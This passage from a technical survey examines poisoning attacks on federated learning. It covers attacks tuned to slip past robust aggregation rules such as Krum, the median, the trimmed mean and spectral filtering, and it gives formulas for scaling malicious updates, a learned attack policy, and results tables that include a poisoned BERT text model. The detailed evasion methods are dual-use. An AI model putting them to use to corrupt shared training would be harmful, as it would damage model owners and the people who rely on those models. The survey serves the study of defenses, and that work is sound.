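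All the malicious clients then send this vector, or vectors very close to it. The attacks differ mostly in how the attacker chooses $\gamma$. The earliest attack sets it by a formula, while later ones test it against the honest updates or the aggregation rule.

### A shift within the honest spread

In *A Little Is Enough*, by Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, the attacker moves every parameter by a multiple $z$ of its standard deviation among honest clients. For parameter $j$, with honest mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, each malicious client sends

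$$v_j=\mu_j+z\,\sigma_j$$

or the same shift in the other direction. The attacker wants $v_j$ to become the median. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients whose values lie even further out than $v_j$. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the attacker looks for the $z$ that leaves two of the 26 honest clients beyond it on average:

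$$\Phi(z)=\frac{26-2}{26}=0.923,\qquad z\approx1.43$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. For $N$ clients and $f$ attackers, the right-hand side is

$$\frac{N-\lfloor N/2+1\rfloor}{N-f}$$

The first version of the paper gives 1.75 for the same example because it divides by all 50 clients instead of the 26 honest ones. At 1.75, the attackers could expect only about one honest client beyond $v_j$. Even at 1.43, two or more honest clients lie beyond $v_j$ for only about 60% of the parameters. For the other parameters, the median falls short of $v_j$, usually only slightly.

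The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule, because the same vector also works against the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Krum selects a lone attacker's small shift, as in the earlier example with −0.14 on every parameter. The limit is $z=1$, where the squared distance from the malicious update to an honest one, $(1+z^2)\sigma^2$ per parameter, reaches the $2\sigma^2$ between two honest ones. Several attackers who send the same vector can go further, because they count as one another's nearest neighbours. With 100 clients and $f=20$, Krum scores each update on 78 neighbours. For a malicious update, 19 of these are copies at distance zero and 59 are honest, so Krum prefers it if

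$$59\,(1+z^2)<78\times2$$

which allows a $z$ of up to about 1.28. The paper gives no separate derivation for Bulyan. It argues that an attack that gets past both Krum and the trimmed mean should also get past a rule that combines them.

The first version of *A Little Is Enough* reports that 20% of clients were enough to cut a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs by 50%. The abstract of the published version reports the same loss with under 25% of clients on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. The attack works only when honest gradients vary enough, because the shift is a multiple of their spread.

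It also weakens quickly if the attacker keeps to the formula and has few clients. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, $z$ is only 0.29, and with four among 20 it is 0.16. Researchers therefore often set $z$ by hand. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, for example, fixes it at 1. The attack is then partly heuristic, because it responds to the honest updates but not to the rule.

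### Turning the step around

Training lowers the loss only if the angle between the server's aggregate and the honest average is less than 90°, so that their inner product is positive. *Fall of Empires* (2019), by Cong Xie, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta, points out that a limit on the distance between the two vectors doesn't guarantee this. If the honest average has a length of 1 and the distance limit is 2, the aggregate can point in the opposite direction and still be within the limit.

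In their attack, called inner-product manipulation, every malicious client sends the honest average with its sign reversed, multiplied by some positive number $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}}=-\varepsilon\,\bar\Delta$$

This takes a large $\varepsilon$ against plain averaging. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the average becomes $(0.8-0.2\,\varepsilon)\,\bar\Delta$, which points backwards only when $\varepsilon$ is above 4.

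An attack on the median can require a much smaller deviation. Suppose five honest clients send −0.19, −0.09, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.21 for a parameter, which average 0.01, and two attackers send −0.001. The median of the seven values is −0.001, so the server moves the parameter the wrong way. A detector that looks for unusual values would not flag −0.001, because it lies near the middle of the honest range and only 0.011 from the average.

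Krum can also select such an update, since it too contains no random noise. For a single attacker, this works roughly as long as

$$(1+\varepsilon)^2\,\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert^2<d\,\sigma^2$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. Early in training, honest updates are long compared with their noise and Krum rejects the reversed one. Near convergence the condition is easy to meet.

A small $\varepsilon$ limits the damage as well as the risk of detection. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* uses a value of 0.1, so a server that adopts the malicious update moves the model backward at a tenth of the speed at which honest training would move it forward. The attack then stalls training more than it destroys a working model. Li, Sun and Zheng point out in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (2022) that the attacker also has to know the average honest update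 in every round, which is usually impossible in practice. They add that the default experiment in *Fall of Empires* had 40% malicious clients, twice the share in most later work.

### Pushing each rule against its honest direction

*A Little Is Enough* shifts a parameter by $z\sigma_j$ whether or not the shift opposes what honest clients want. On some parameters it pushes the model the way it was already going. Fang and colleagues remove this waste. Let $s_j$ be 1 if parameter $j$ would rise in this round without an attack and −1 if it would fall. The attacker then chooses the malicious updates to maximize

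$$s^{\top}\big[A(\text{all updates before the attack})-A(\text{malicious and honest updates})\big]$$

where $A$ is the server's rule. The expression is large when the attack lowers the parameters that should rise and raises those that should fall. Fang and colleagues also tried an objective that ignored the direction. Against Krum it worked about as well, but against the median and trimmed mean the directed version did much more damage.

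Because the objective contains the rule, the attacker needs a separate solution for each kind of rule. For Krum, the malicious clients send updates at or very near $-\lambda s$, and the attacker looks for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects one of them. Suppose, as in the example above, that 20 of 100 clients are malicious and that the honest values for every parameter average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Each malicious update again has 19 near-copies that replace honest updates among its nearest neighbours, and Krum still selects one at a $\lambda$ of up to about 0.17. The server then lowers each parameter by about 0.17, when the honest average would have raised it by 0.01.

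To attack the median or trimmed mean, the attackers choose their values separately for each parameter. If honest clients would raise the parameter, all the attackers send values below the lowest honest one. If honest clients would lower it, the attackers send values above the highest. Fang and colleagues state that no other choice moves the trimmed mean further in the direction opposite to the honest change. The attackers stay close to the honest range only to avoid looking like outliers.

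The table compares three choices for 20 attackers among 100 clients. It assumes that honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the trimmed mean cuts 20 values at each end.

| Attackers' distance from the honest mean | Shift of the median | Shift of the trimmed mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| $0.29\,\sigma$ (formula of *A Little Is Enough*) | $0.29\,\sigma$ | $0.10\,\sigma$ |
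| $1\,\sigma$ | $0.32\,\sigma$ | $0.31\,\sigma$ |
| Beyond every honest value | $0.32\,\sigma$ | $0.42\,\sigma$ |

The median barely changes after the first row because it depends only on which side the attackers are on. The trimmed mean keeps shifting, even though in the last row it discards every malicious value. It cuts 20 attackers at one end and 20 honest clients at the other, and losing honest values from only one end shifts the mean. With $\sigma=0.14$ and an honest average of 0.01, the attack turns a step of +0.01 into about −0.035 under the median and −0.05 under the trimmed mean. Both steps are much smaller than Krum's −0.17.

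In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, 20 of 100 clients were malicious, all clients took part in every round, and the classes were spread unevenly among them. The table gives the percentage of test inputs the model got wrong before and after an attack by a full-information attacker. The models were neural networks except in the first row.

| Data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
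| Handwritten digits, linear classifier | 14 → 80 | 12 → 52 | 13 → 29 |
| Handwritten digits | 11 → 77 | 6 → 23 | 6 → 32 |
| Clothing pictures | 16 → 91 | 10 → 28 | 9 → 29 |
| Tissue images | 29 → 81 | 17 → 69 | 17 → 63 |
| Breast-cancer records | 3 → 17 | 2 → 15 | 3 → 18 |

Under Krum, the clothing model was no better than guessing among ten classes. Malicious clients who only swapped the labels in their data left it at 16%. An attacker who couldn't see the honest updates did almost as well against Krum, but often did less well against the other two rules.

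These models are small and several years old, so the comparison between rules now matters more than the absolute numbers. In a separate test on 6,000 digits, the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the error under plain averaging from 10% to 69%. The trimmed mean limited the error to 32% and the median to 21%, so both helped considerably even against attacks made for them. Krum, which uses a single update unchanged, had an error of 89%, worse than plain averaging.

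The same test included an older attack that searches for the most harmful training examples. The search took ten days on a graphics card and produced 240 examples, which raised the error of a centrally trained model from 10% to 16%. In the federated test, they raised the error by at most two percentage points under the three robust rules.

A server that watches for a sudden loss of accuracy may not notice the directed attack. If the attackers are present from the start, the training error still falls and then levels off, but at a higher value. Fang and colleagues also let the server keep the model from whichever round did best on the test data, but the error on the digits network was still 70% under Krum, 32% under the median and 18% under the trimmed mean.

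The attack began to work once attackers made up more than 10% to 15% of the clients. It was stronger when data differed more between honest clients (except against Krum, where the error fluctuated) and weaker when clients trained for more steps before sending an update.

### What knowing the rule adds

Fang and colleagues also measured error rates when the attacker prepares for the wrong aggregation rule. The figures are percentages for the linear classifier on digits, and the attacker sees only its own clients.

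| Attack designed for | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Krum | 70 | 15 | 18 |
| Trimmed mean | 14 | 25 | 20 |

An attack designed for the trimmed mean is useless if the server turns out to use Krum. The best attack on the trimmed mean uses values outside the honest range, which put the malicious update far from every honest one. At 2.5 standard deviations, its Krum score on the scale used earlier would be $59\,(1+2.5^2)$, or about 430, compared with 156 for an honest update, and Krum selects the update with the lowest score. An attack designed for Krum, which stays close enough to the honest updates to be selected, still shifts the result of the coordinate-wise rules a little.

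### Staying within the honest distances

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) proposed two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, for an attacker who doesn't know the rule. The attacker fixes a harmful direction $p$, such as the opposite of the honest average or of its signs, and searches for the largest scaling factor $\gamma$ at which the malicious update is still no more of an outlier than an honest one. The two attacks differ in how they measure this.

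Under Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\lVert\Delta_{\text{mal}}-\Delta_i\rVert\ \le\ \max_{i,j}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert$$

Under Min-Sum, its total squared distance to the honest updates may not exceed that of the most isolated honest client:

$$\sum_i\lVert\Delta_{\text{mal}}-\Delta_i\rVert^2\ \le\ \max_i\sum_j\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

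The second condition, Min-Sum, requires only that the malicious update be no further from the honest average than the furthest honest update is. This is because, for any vector, the sum of squared distances to the honest updates equals a constant plus the number of honest clients times the vector's squared distance to the honest average.

If five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the attacker pushes downwards, Min-Max and Min-Sum both stop it at 0.8. If the last client has unusual data and sends 6.2 instead, the average rises to 2.0. Min-Max still stops the attacker at 0.8, because a lower value would be too far from 6.2. Min-Sum lets the attacker go down to −2.2, which is as far below the average as 6.2 is above it, so one honest client with unusual data can give the attacker much more room.

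Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also have a version for an attacker who knows the rule. It drops the distance conditions and searches for the $\gamma$ that moves the rule's own output furthest from the honest average:

$$\max_\gamma\ \big\lVert\,\bar\Delta-A(\Delta_{\text{mal}},\dots,\Delta_{\text{mal}},\Delta_{\text{honest}})\,\big\rVert$$

The table of shifts shows roughly how much an attacker gains by knowing the rule. When clients have similar data, the distance conditions hold the attacker to about one standard deviation per parameter in a large model, which moves the trimmed mean by $0.31\,\sigma$. An attacker who tests values against the trimmed mean itself could go past every honest value and move the trimmed mean by $0.42\,\sigma$. Against the median, the two attackers would do equally well.

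*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) compares several of these attacks with 20% malicious clients. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on handwritten digits and then on CIFAR-10. Only Fang and colleagues' attack uses knowledge of the aggregation rule.

| Rule | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging | 5.0 / 38.9 | 17.7 / 22.1 | 9.4 / 23.6 | 85.2 / 72.2 |
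| Median | 8.0 / 18.8 | 11.4 / 20.5 | 12.5 / 19.5 | 14.3 / 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.9 / 38.6 | 13.6 / 16.0 | 11.0 / 17.2 | 21.3 / 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 7.7 / 22.4 | 9.1 / 20.6 | 10.3 / 18.2 | 11.9 / 12.6 |

The rule-specific attack did the most damage in seven of the eight comparisons and the least in the eighth, Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10. Min-Max and Min-Sum did more damage than *A Little Is Enough* under every rule on digits but less in six of eight cases on CIFAR-10, so searching for the largest permitted $\gamma$ did not reliably help. Mouri and colleagues were testing these attacks as rivals to their own and had no reason to tune them well, so the figures are better evidence that an attack works than that it doesn't.

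### How the attacks rank in a large benchmark

The most extensive comparison is *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2025 paper by Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues. It runs 15 attacks against 17 defenses on digits and CIFAR-10. Clients have similar data in half of the runs and non-IID data in the other half. Separately, clients send one gradient per round in half of the runs and train for several local epochs in the rest.

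The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, averaged over the defenses and these set-ups. It also includes two crude attacks for comparison. In one, malicious clients send random noise, and in the other, they reverse the sign of their honest update.

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attack | 95.1 | 71.2 |
| Random noise | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Sign reversal | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 57.6 | 70.1 |
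| Inner-product manipulation | 56.4 | 65.5 |
| Fang and colleagues | 60.9 | 50.5 |
| Min-Max | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| Min-Sum | 57.3 | 65.7 |

On digits, the attacks did similar damage, except for random noise, which did the least. On CIFAR-10, random noise and the attack of Fang and colleagues did the most damage, while *A Little Is Enough* lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Taken at face value, the ranking suggests that careful design hardly helps.

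But averaging over defenses makes simple attacks look stronger than they are. Suppose one attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10% under a weak defense but leaves it at 90% under a strong one, while another attack cuts it to 60% under both. The first attack gives the lower average accuracy, 50% against 60%, but an operator with the strong defense has to worry only about the second. *SoK* itself notes that rules such as Krum and the median can handle simple attacks effectively, and that these attacks do well against defenses that look for outliers without using a robust statistic.

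The benchmark also doesn't test attackers who adapt fully to each defense. It describes the Krum version of Fang and colleagues' attack, and its 15 attacks don't include the rule-specific version of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack. The table therefore ranks attacks that are mostly not tailored to the defense being tested.

*SoK* attributes the poor result of *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10 to the formula, which gave too small a $z$, and says the attack would have needed manual tuning. A difference in $z$ could also explain why Mouri and colleagues report much larger losses for the same attack and dataset, though the models and defenses differ too.

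The attacks did much more damage when data was non-IID, which the averages obscure. When clients sent one gradient per round on digits, Min-Max left accuracy at 87.2% with similar data but only 27.6% with non-IID data. Min-Sum fell from 87.9% to 26.0% and *A Little Is Enough* from 88.7% to 31.6%. Without an attack, the change in data lowered accuracy by only about three points. All three attacks set their limits based on the spread of the honest updates, and non-IID data widens that spread.

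The attacks were generally weaker when clients trained locally for several epochs, as they normally do in federated averaging, than when they sent single gradients. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, the attack of Fang and colleagues left accuracy at 29.1% with single gradients and 54.8% with longer training. But *A Little Is Enough* was stronger with longer training on digits with similar data, where accuracy was 88.7% with single gradients and 53.1% with longer training. The benchmark's claim that all such attacks are stronger with single gradients is therefore too broad.

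In a further test on digits, the malicious share rose from 10% to 48%. Average accuracy fell by 31% under the attack of Fang and colleagues and by 35% under sign reversal, but by only 15% under random noise. Adaptation also takes more computing time, since searching for an update that Krum accepts made each round 97 times as long as ordinary training.

### A policy learned for the whole of training

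In all the attacks so far, the attacker plans one round at a time, as in most hand-designed backdoor attacks. Li, Sun and Zheng instead let the attacker learn a policy, a function that chooses each update based partly on its effect in later rounds.

They describe training as a Markov decision process, the standard model for decisions in sequence. The state consists of the current shared model and the number of attackers the server has selected in the round. The action is the update they send. The reward is the change in the loss $F$ between one attack and the next:

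$$r_\tau=F(w_{\tau+1})-F(w_\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ counts only the rounds in which at least one attacker takes part. The rewards add up to the last loss minus the first, because the intermediate losses cancel. If three successive rewards are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9, the loss has risen by 1.2 in total. An attacker who looked only one round ahead would have avoided the −0.2, even if that step had made the 0.9 possible.

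The attacker practises on a simulator, because a learning algorithm needs far more attempts than one real training run allows. It knows the server's rule, the learning rate and the fraction of clients sampled, and it uses its own data and the changes in the shared model to estimate what the honest clients' data look like. It then runs many simulated attacks while the real training continues.

For a large network, an update has too many entries to learn one by one, so the policy chooses only three numbers. The attacker searches for a bad model $w$ by gradient ascent, which means training in reverse, on the objective

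$$(1-\lambda)\,F(w)+\lambda\cos(w_t-w,\ \bar g)$$

where $\bar g$ is the estimated average honest gradient. The first term rewards a high loss, and the second rewards an update that points in roughly the honest direction. The policy sets the weight $\lambda$, the number of ascent steps, and a factor that scales the result to a length the rule will accept.

The main experiment trained a model on handwritten digits for 1,000 rounds, sampling ten of 100 clients each round. Twenty of the 100 were malicious. Under Krum, the attack cut accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, soon after it began in round 100. Against a stronger defense, which clips the updates and then takes the median, average accuracy was about 50%. The attack outperformed inner-product manipulation and the attack of Fang and colleagues against both defenses, even though attackers using those two methods could see the honest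 updates and start in round 0.

The learned policy's advantage comes from keeping accuracy low after it drops, as one episode in the run with the clipped median shows. Around round 200, the server happened to sample five attackers at once, and accuracy dropped sharply under every attack. It soon recovered under the one-round attacks but stayed low under the learned policy.

Every rule here fails in rounds like this, where attackers make up half of a small sample. Such rounds occur about once in 40 in this set-up, and about one round in nine has more than three attackers, which is Krum's limit. The policy takes the number of selected attackers into account, so it can learn to exploit these rounds.

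The attack doesn't depend entirely on rounds that sample at least five attackers, though. It still worked with only eight malicious clients, when such a round would hardly ever occur in 1,000 rounds. The two older attacks did no significant damage even with ten malicious clients. With seven, none of the attacks did.

The learned policy was less predictable than the older attacks. When Li, Sun and Zheng repeated the experiment with different random seeds, the results varied widely between learned policies at two of the three levels of non-IID data they tested. Even so, its worst runs did more damage than the best runs of the other attacks.

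## Can rules with stronger guarantees be beaten?

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean let an attacker shift the combined update further in larger models, because small changes to many parameters add up to a large one. Some rules from robust statistics have guarantees that don't weaken in this way as models grow. In early federated tests, these rules stopped or greatly weakened the known attacks, but an attack designed for them later broke their practical versions.

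### What makes a rule strong

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, call a rule strong if its worst-case bias, measured against the natural spread of honest updates, doesn't grow with the number of parameters $d$. Honest updates vary more in some directions than in others. Let $\sigma_{\max}$ be their standard deviation in the direction where they vary most, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the malicious share of the clients. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on the bias are

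$$\text{weak: }\ \sqrt{\varepsilon d}\;\sigma_{\max}\qquad\qquad\text{strong: }\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\sigma_{\max}$$

Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median are all weak in this sense.

A strong bound is possible because malicious updates can't move the average far without adding variance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the updates lies at a distance $D$ from the rest, it shifts the average by $\varepsilon D$ and adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ in that direction. With 20% of the updates at a distance of 5, the shift is 1 and the added variance is 4. At a distance of 10, the shift is 2 but the added variance is 16. A server that removes updates until no direction has a variance above some threshold $\xi$ therefore limits the shift to about

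$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,\xi}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

regardless of the number of parameters.

The Tukey median, a rule with a strong bound, dates from 1960, but the known ways to compute it take time exponential in $d$. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that far faster methods could work on real data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then applied two such methods, Filtering and No-Regret, to federated learning.

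They compared the error of the final model under each rule, assuming a strongly convex loss and clients with $n$ examples each from the same distribution. Attackers add an error on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon d/n}$ under the median and trimmed mean, and $\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$ under the strong rules. With a million parameters ($d$), 100 examples per client ($n$) and 10% malicious clients ($\varepsilon$), these are about 32 and 0.03. Limited data also adds an error of at least order $\sqrt{d/(nN)}$ under every method, where $N$ is the number of clients. With 100 clients this is 10, so the total bound stays large even under the strong rules unless there is far more data.

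### Filtering by the direction of greatest variance

In spectral filtering, the server finds the direction $v$ in which the updates vary most. If the variance in that direction is below $\xi$, it averages the updates and stops. Otherwise it measures how far each update lies from the average $\mu$ in that direction, reduces the weights $c_i$ accordingly, and starts again:

$$\tau_i=\langle\Delta_i-\mu,\,v\rangle^2,\qquad c_i\leftarrow c_i\Big(1-\frac{\tau_i}{\tau_{\max}}\Big)$$

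If the largest squared distance in a round is 100, the server multiplies the weights of updates with squared distances of 100, 25 and 1 by 0, 0.75 and 0.99. No-Regret works similarly but reduces weights more gradually and limits the weight of any one update.

The threshold has to be above the honest variance, or the server would remove honest updates. Implementations have used $\xi=\sqrt{20}\,\sigma_{\max}^2$, or about 4.5 times the honest variance, while theoretical analyses suggest 9 times. Both choices require the server to estimate $\sigma_{\max}$, for instance from a small set of clean data.

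Filtering can catch the attack that shifted every parameter slightly to get past Krum. In the earlier example, honest values had a standard deviation of 0.14, and a shift of 0.15 on each of a million parameters added up to a distance of 150. If 20 of 100 clients send such an update, they add a variance of $0.2\times0.8\times150^2=3{,}600$ in one direction.

The honest updates in this example vary more than the per-parameter variance of 0.02 suggests. Over a million parameters, the total variance is 20,000. Eighty honest updates can differ from their average in at most 79 directions, so at least one direction has a variance of about 250. The threshold is then about 1,100, still well below 3,600. However, $\sigma_{\max}$ is about 16 instead of 0.14, and it grows with the model as long as there are fewer clients than parameters. A strong bound is independent of dimension only as a multiple of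 $\sigma_{\max}$, and Choudhary and colleagues note that $\sigma_{\max}$ may itself depend on $d$.

The server has to search for the direction again after each removal. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who proposed Min-Max and Min-Sum, also proposed DnC, a defense that looks for outliers without repeating the search in this way. Choudhary and colleagues defeated it with a decoy. One malicious client sends an update very far away in one direction, and the others send updates less far away at right angles to it. DnC finds the decoy's direction and removes the decoy, but keeps the others. In a test on 1,000 parameters, the bias kept growing as the attackers moved further out. Choudhary and colleagues wrote their own version of DnC for the test because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's code did not include it.

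### How HiDRA uses the whole allowance

HiDRA, the attack of Choudhary and colleagues, exploits the gap between the honest variance and the threshold. All malicious clients send the same update, which lies opposite to the honest average and just close enough to keep the variance below $\xi$. Its distance from the honest average is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\xi-\sigma_{\max}^2}{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2}}$$

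and the resulting bias is $\varepsilon D$.

If $\sigma_{\max}=1$, $\xi=4.47$ and 20% of clients are malicious, the distance is 4.5 and the bias is 0.91. The variance in the attack's direction is then about 4.1. In every other direction the malicious updates are closer to the average, so the server removes nothing. With 5% malicious clients, the distance can grow to 8.5, but the bias falls to 0.43. A quarter as many attackers therefore cause about half as much bias, as a bound proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ predicts.

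HiDRA therefore reaches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. A better proof could reduce the constant, but it couldn't replace $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with something that shrinks faster.

### Why working in blocks weakens the guarantee

Finding the direction of greatest variance exactly takes time proportional to $d^3$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic scaling, a million parameters would take almost five years. Practical versions therefore split each update into blocks, typically of 1,000 parameters, filter each block separately and join the results.

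An attacker can then use the whole allowance in every block. Biases in different blocks are at right angles, so their squares add up. With a bias of $b$ in each of $c$ blocks, the total is

$$\sqrt{b^2+b^2+\dots+b^2}=b\sqrt c$$

Suppose there are four blocks, with the same numbers as in the last example. The bias is 0.91 in each block, so the total is $0.91\times\sqrt4=1.82$. The variance in each block is at most 4.1, which is below the threshold, so filtering block by block misses the attack. A server that filtered whole updates would catch it. The malicious updates lie 4.5 from the average in each block but 9.1 overall, which raises the variance in the combined direction to about 14, three times the threshold.

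The total bias is again proportional to $\sqrt d$, because the number of blocks grows with the model. A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 blocks, which multiplies the bias by 18, and one with 1.7 million parameters multiplies it by 41.

With few clients, however, filtering whole updates helps less than these factors suggest. In the example with a million parameters and 80 honest clients, $\sigma_{\max}$ is about 16 for a whole update, so an attacker who stays below the threshold can cause a bias of about 14. If honest noise is independent across parameters, filtering in blocks of 1,000 parameters raises this bias only to about 18. The median would allow a bias of about 45. Filtering whole updates gains the full factor of $\sqrt c$ only when there are many more clients than parameters.

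Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental. They construct a family of inputs for which the output of any strong rule could be used, with little extra computation, to find the approximate direction of greatest variance. A fast strong rule would therefore give a fast way to find that direction. The fastest method they know takes time proportional to $n^2d$ or $d^3$, whichever is smaller, where $n$ is now the number of updates, but they don't prove that a faster one is impossible.

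If the server compares pairs of updates instead of pairs of parameters, its computation scales with $n^2d$ instead of $d^3$. For a round with 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, $n^2d$ is about $1.7\times10^{10}$ and $d^3$ is about $5\times10^{18}$, so the amount of computation does not force the server to use blocks.

### What the attack did to trained models

Choudhary and colleagues tested HiDRA on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 photographs. Of the 100 clients, 20 were malicious, and all had data from the same distribution. The server filtered in blocks of 1,000. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points. In the partial-knowledge case, the attacker estimated the honest average from its own clients' updates.

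| Data | Filtering, full information | Filtering, partial knowledge | No-Regret, full information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 87 | 86 | 87 |
| Clothing pictures | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 26 | not tested |

On digits, accuracy under Filtering fell from 94% to 7%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Inner-product manipulation and Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum had little effect on either rule. The server detected every update from Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean in the 20 rounds tested, but removing them one at a time was so slow that Choudhary and colleagues did not complete the training. On CIFAR-10, No-Regret would have taken several days for a single model.

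The bias measured in round 10 closely matched the predicted growth with $\sqrt d$. Smaller groups of attackers also did damage. With 5% malicious clients, accuracy on clothing pictures fell by 74%, and with 10%, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by over 20%. (The first figure is slightly higher than the loss with 20% malicious clients, so differences of a few points probably mean little.)

These results cover one type of small network and only IID data, and the attacker knew the threshold. HiDRA does not hide that all malicious clients send the same vector, so Choudhary and colleagues expect that a defense designed for HiDRA could detect the attack.

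### A faster filter

In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), Lee, Kolluri and colleagues responded with RandEigen, a filter that needs neither blocks nor a preset threshold. Two of HiDRA's three authors also worked on this paper. RandEigen's running time is roughly proportional to $Nd$, the total amount of data the server receives.

The server first compresses each update with a random projection, which replaces its $d$ numbers with far fewer random combinations of them. With the setting that Lee and colleagues use, a million parameters become about 1,400 numbers, and the distances between updates usually change by at most 10%. The server then estimates the direction of greatest variance among the compressed updates by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the covariance matrix to turn it towards that direction.

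The server removes updates at random, each with a probability proportional to its distance from the average in that direction. If the furthest update is at distance 10, the server always removes it, and it removes an update at distance 1 with probability 10%. It then repeats the search. At the end, it averages the original, uncompressed versions of the remaining updates.

The server stops after $2\varepsilon N$ iterations, when at most $(1-5\varepsilon)N$ updates remain, or when the largest variance changes by at most one part in 100,000 between two iterations. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen in its own system, calls the last condition a heuristic. Removing even one of 100 updates would usually change the variance by more than this threshold, so it is unclear how often this condition ends the process.

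Lee and colleagues compared RandEigen with the block versions of Filtering and No-Regret, again with 20% malicious clients. The table gives accuracy in percent. The text model is BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters, which they trained to tell positive from negative sentences.

| Data and attack | No defense | Filtering | No-Regret | RandEigen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits, no attack | 94.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
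| Digits, HiDRA | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 93.4 |
| Clothing pictures, no attack | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Clothing pictures, HiDRA | 8.8 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| Text, no attack | 94.5 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Text, HiDRA | 44.8 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 92.7 |

RandEigen took two to three seconds per round on the image tasks, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the other two. It worked with up to 33% malicious clients. Beyond that, either accuracy dropped sharply or the attack succeeded as often as it did with no defense.

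These results show that RandEigen stops HiDRA, but HiDRA's updates were designed to stay below fixed thresholds in separate blocks. Lee and colleagues say that the attack is overfitted to such thresholds, and they did not test an attack designed for RandEigen. Their experiment also filtered whole updates and dropped the threshold at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

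### Which claims hold

HiDRA shows that the strong bound is tight. This theoretical result doesn't contradict the guarantee, since the bias in a single block never exceeds the bound. The attack on trained models broke implementations of Filtering and No-Regret that apply the guarantee to each block but not to the whole update.

The claim that a faster algorithm restored the guarantee is harder to accept in full. Lee and colleagues prove that, on average over the algorithm's random choices, the bias is at most

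$$\sqrt{20}\,\Big(\frac2\varepsilon+2\Big)\,\sigma_{\max}$$

This bound doesn't contain $d$, but it grows as the malicious share shrinks, while the strong bound above falls with $\sqrt\varepsilon$. It allows a bias of 116 $\sigma_{\max}$ with one malicious client in 12, and about 900 $\sigma_{\max}$ with one in 100. HiDRA's bias in a single block with one malicious client in 12 is about 0.56 $\sigma_{\max}$, so the proof guarantees much less than the experiments suggest.

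The proof also requires that at most one client in 12 is malicious, while the main tests used one in five. At $\varepsilon = 1/5$, $(1-5\varepsilon)N$ is zero, so the condition meant to stop the server from removing too many honest updates has no effect. The proof further assumes that the honest updates are stable, meaning roughly that their average barely changes if the server leaves out up to a fraction $5\varepsilon$ of them. This assumption would be harder to meet if clients had very different data.

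Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first strong rule with a running time of this order. But Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge had already published a method in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) whose error is optimal up to a constant factor. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, its running time is proportional to $Nd$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes another fast method that builds on filtering, and Zhu and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that such methods could speed up their own rules.

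Choudhary and colleagues object that these methods are impractical. They give the running time of the 2018 method as $Nd/\varepsilon^6$, which is over 15,000 times $Nd$ when 20% of clients are malicious, and they know of no solver that could run it efficiently on large models. They say the filtering-based method requires knowing how many directions the attackers use. RandEigen therefore has a stronger claim to be the first practical rule of this kind than to be the first in theory.

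### Whether bounded bias rules out a backdoor

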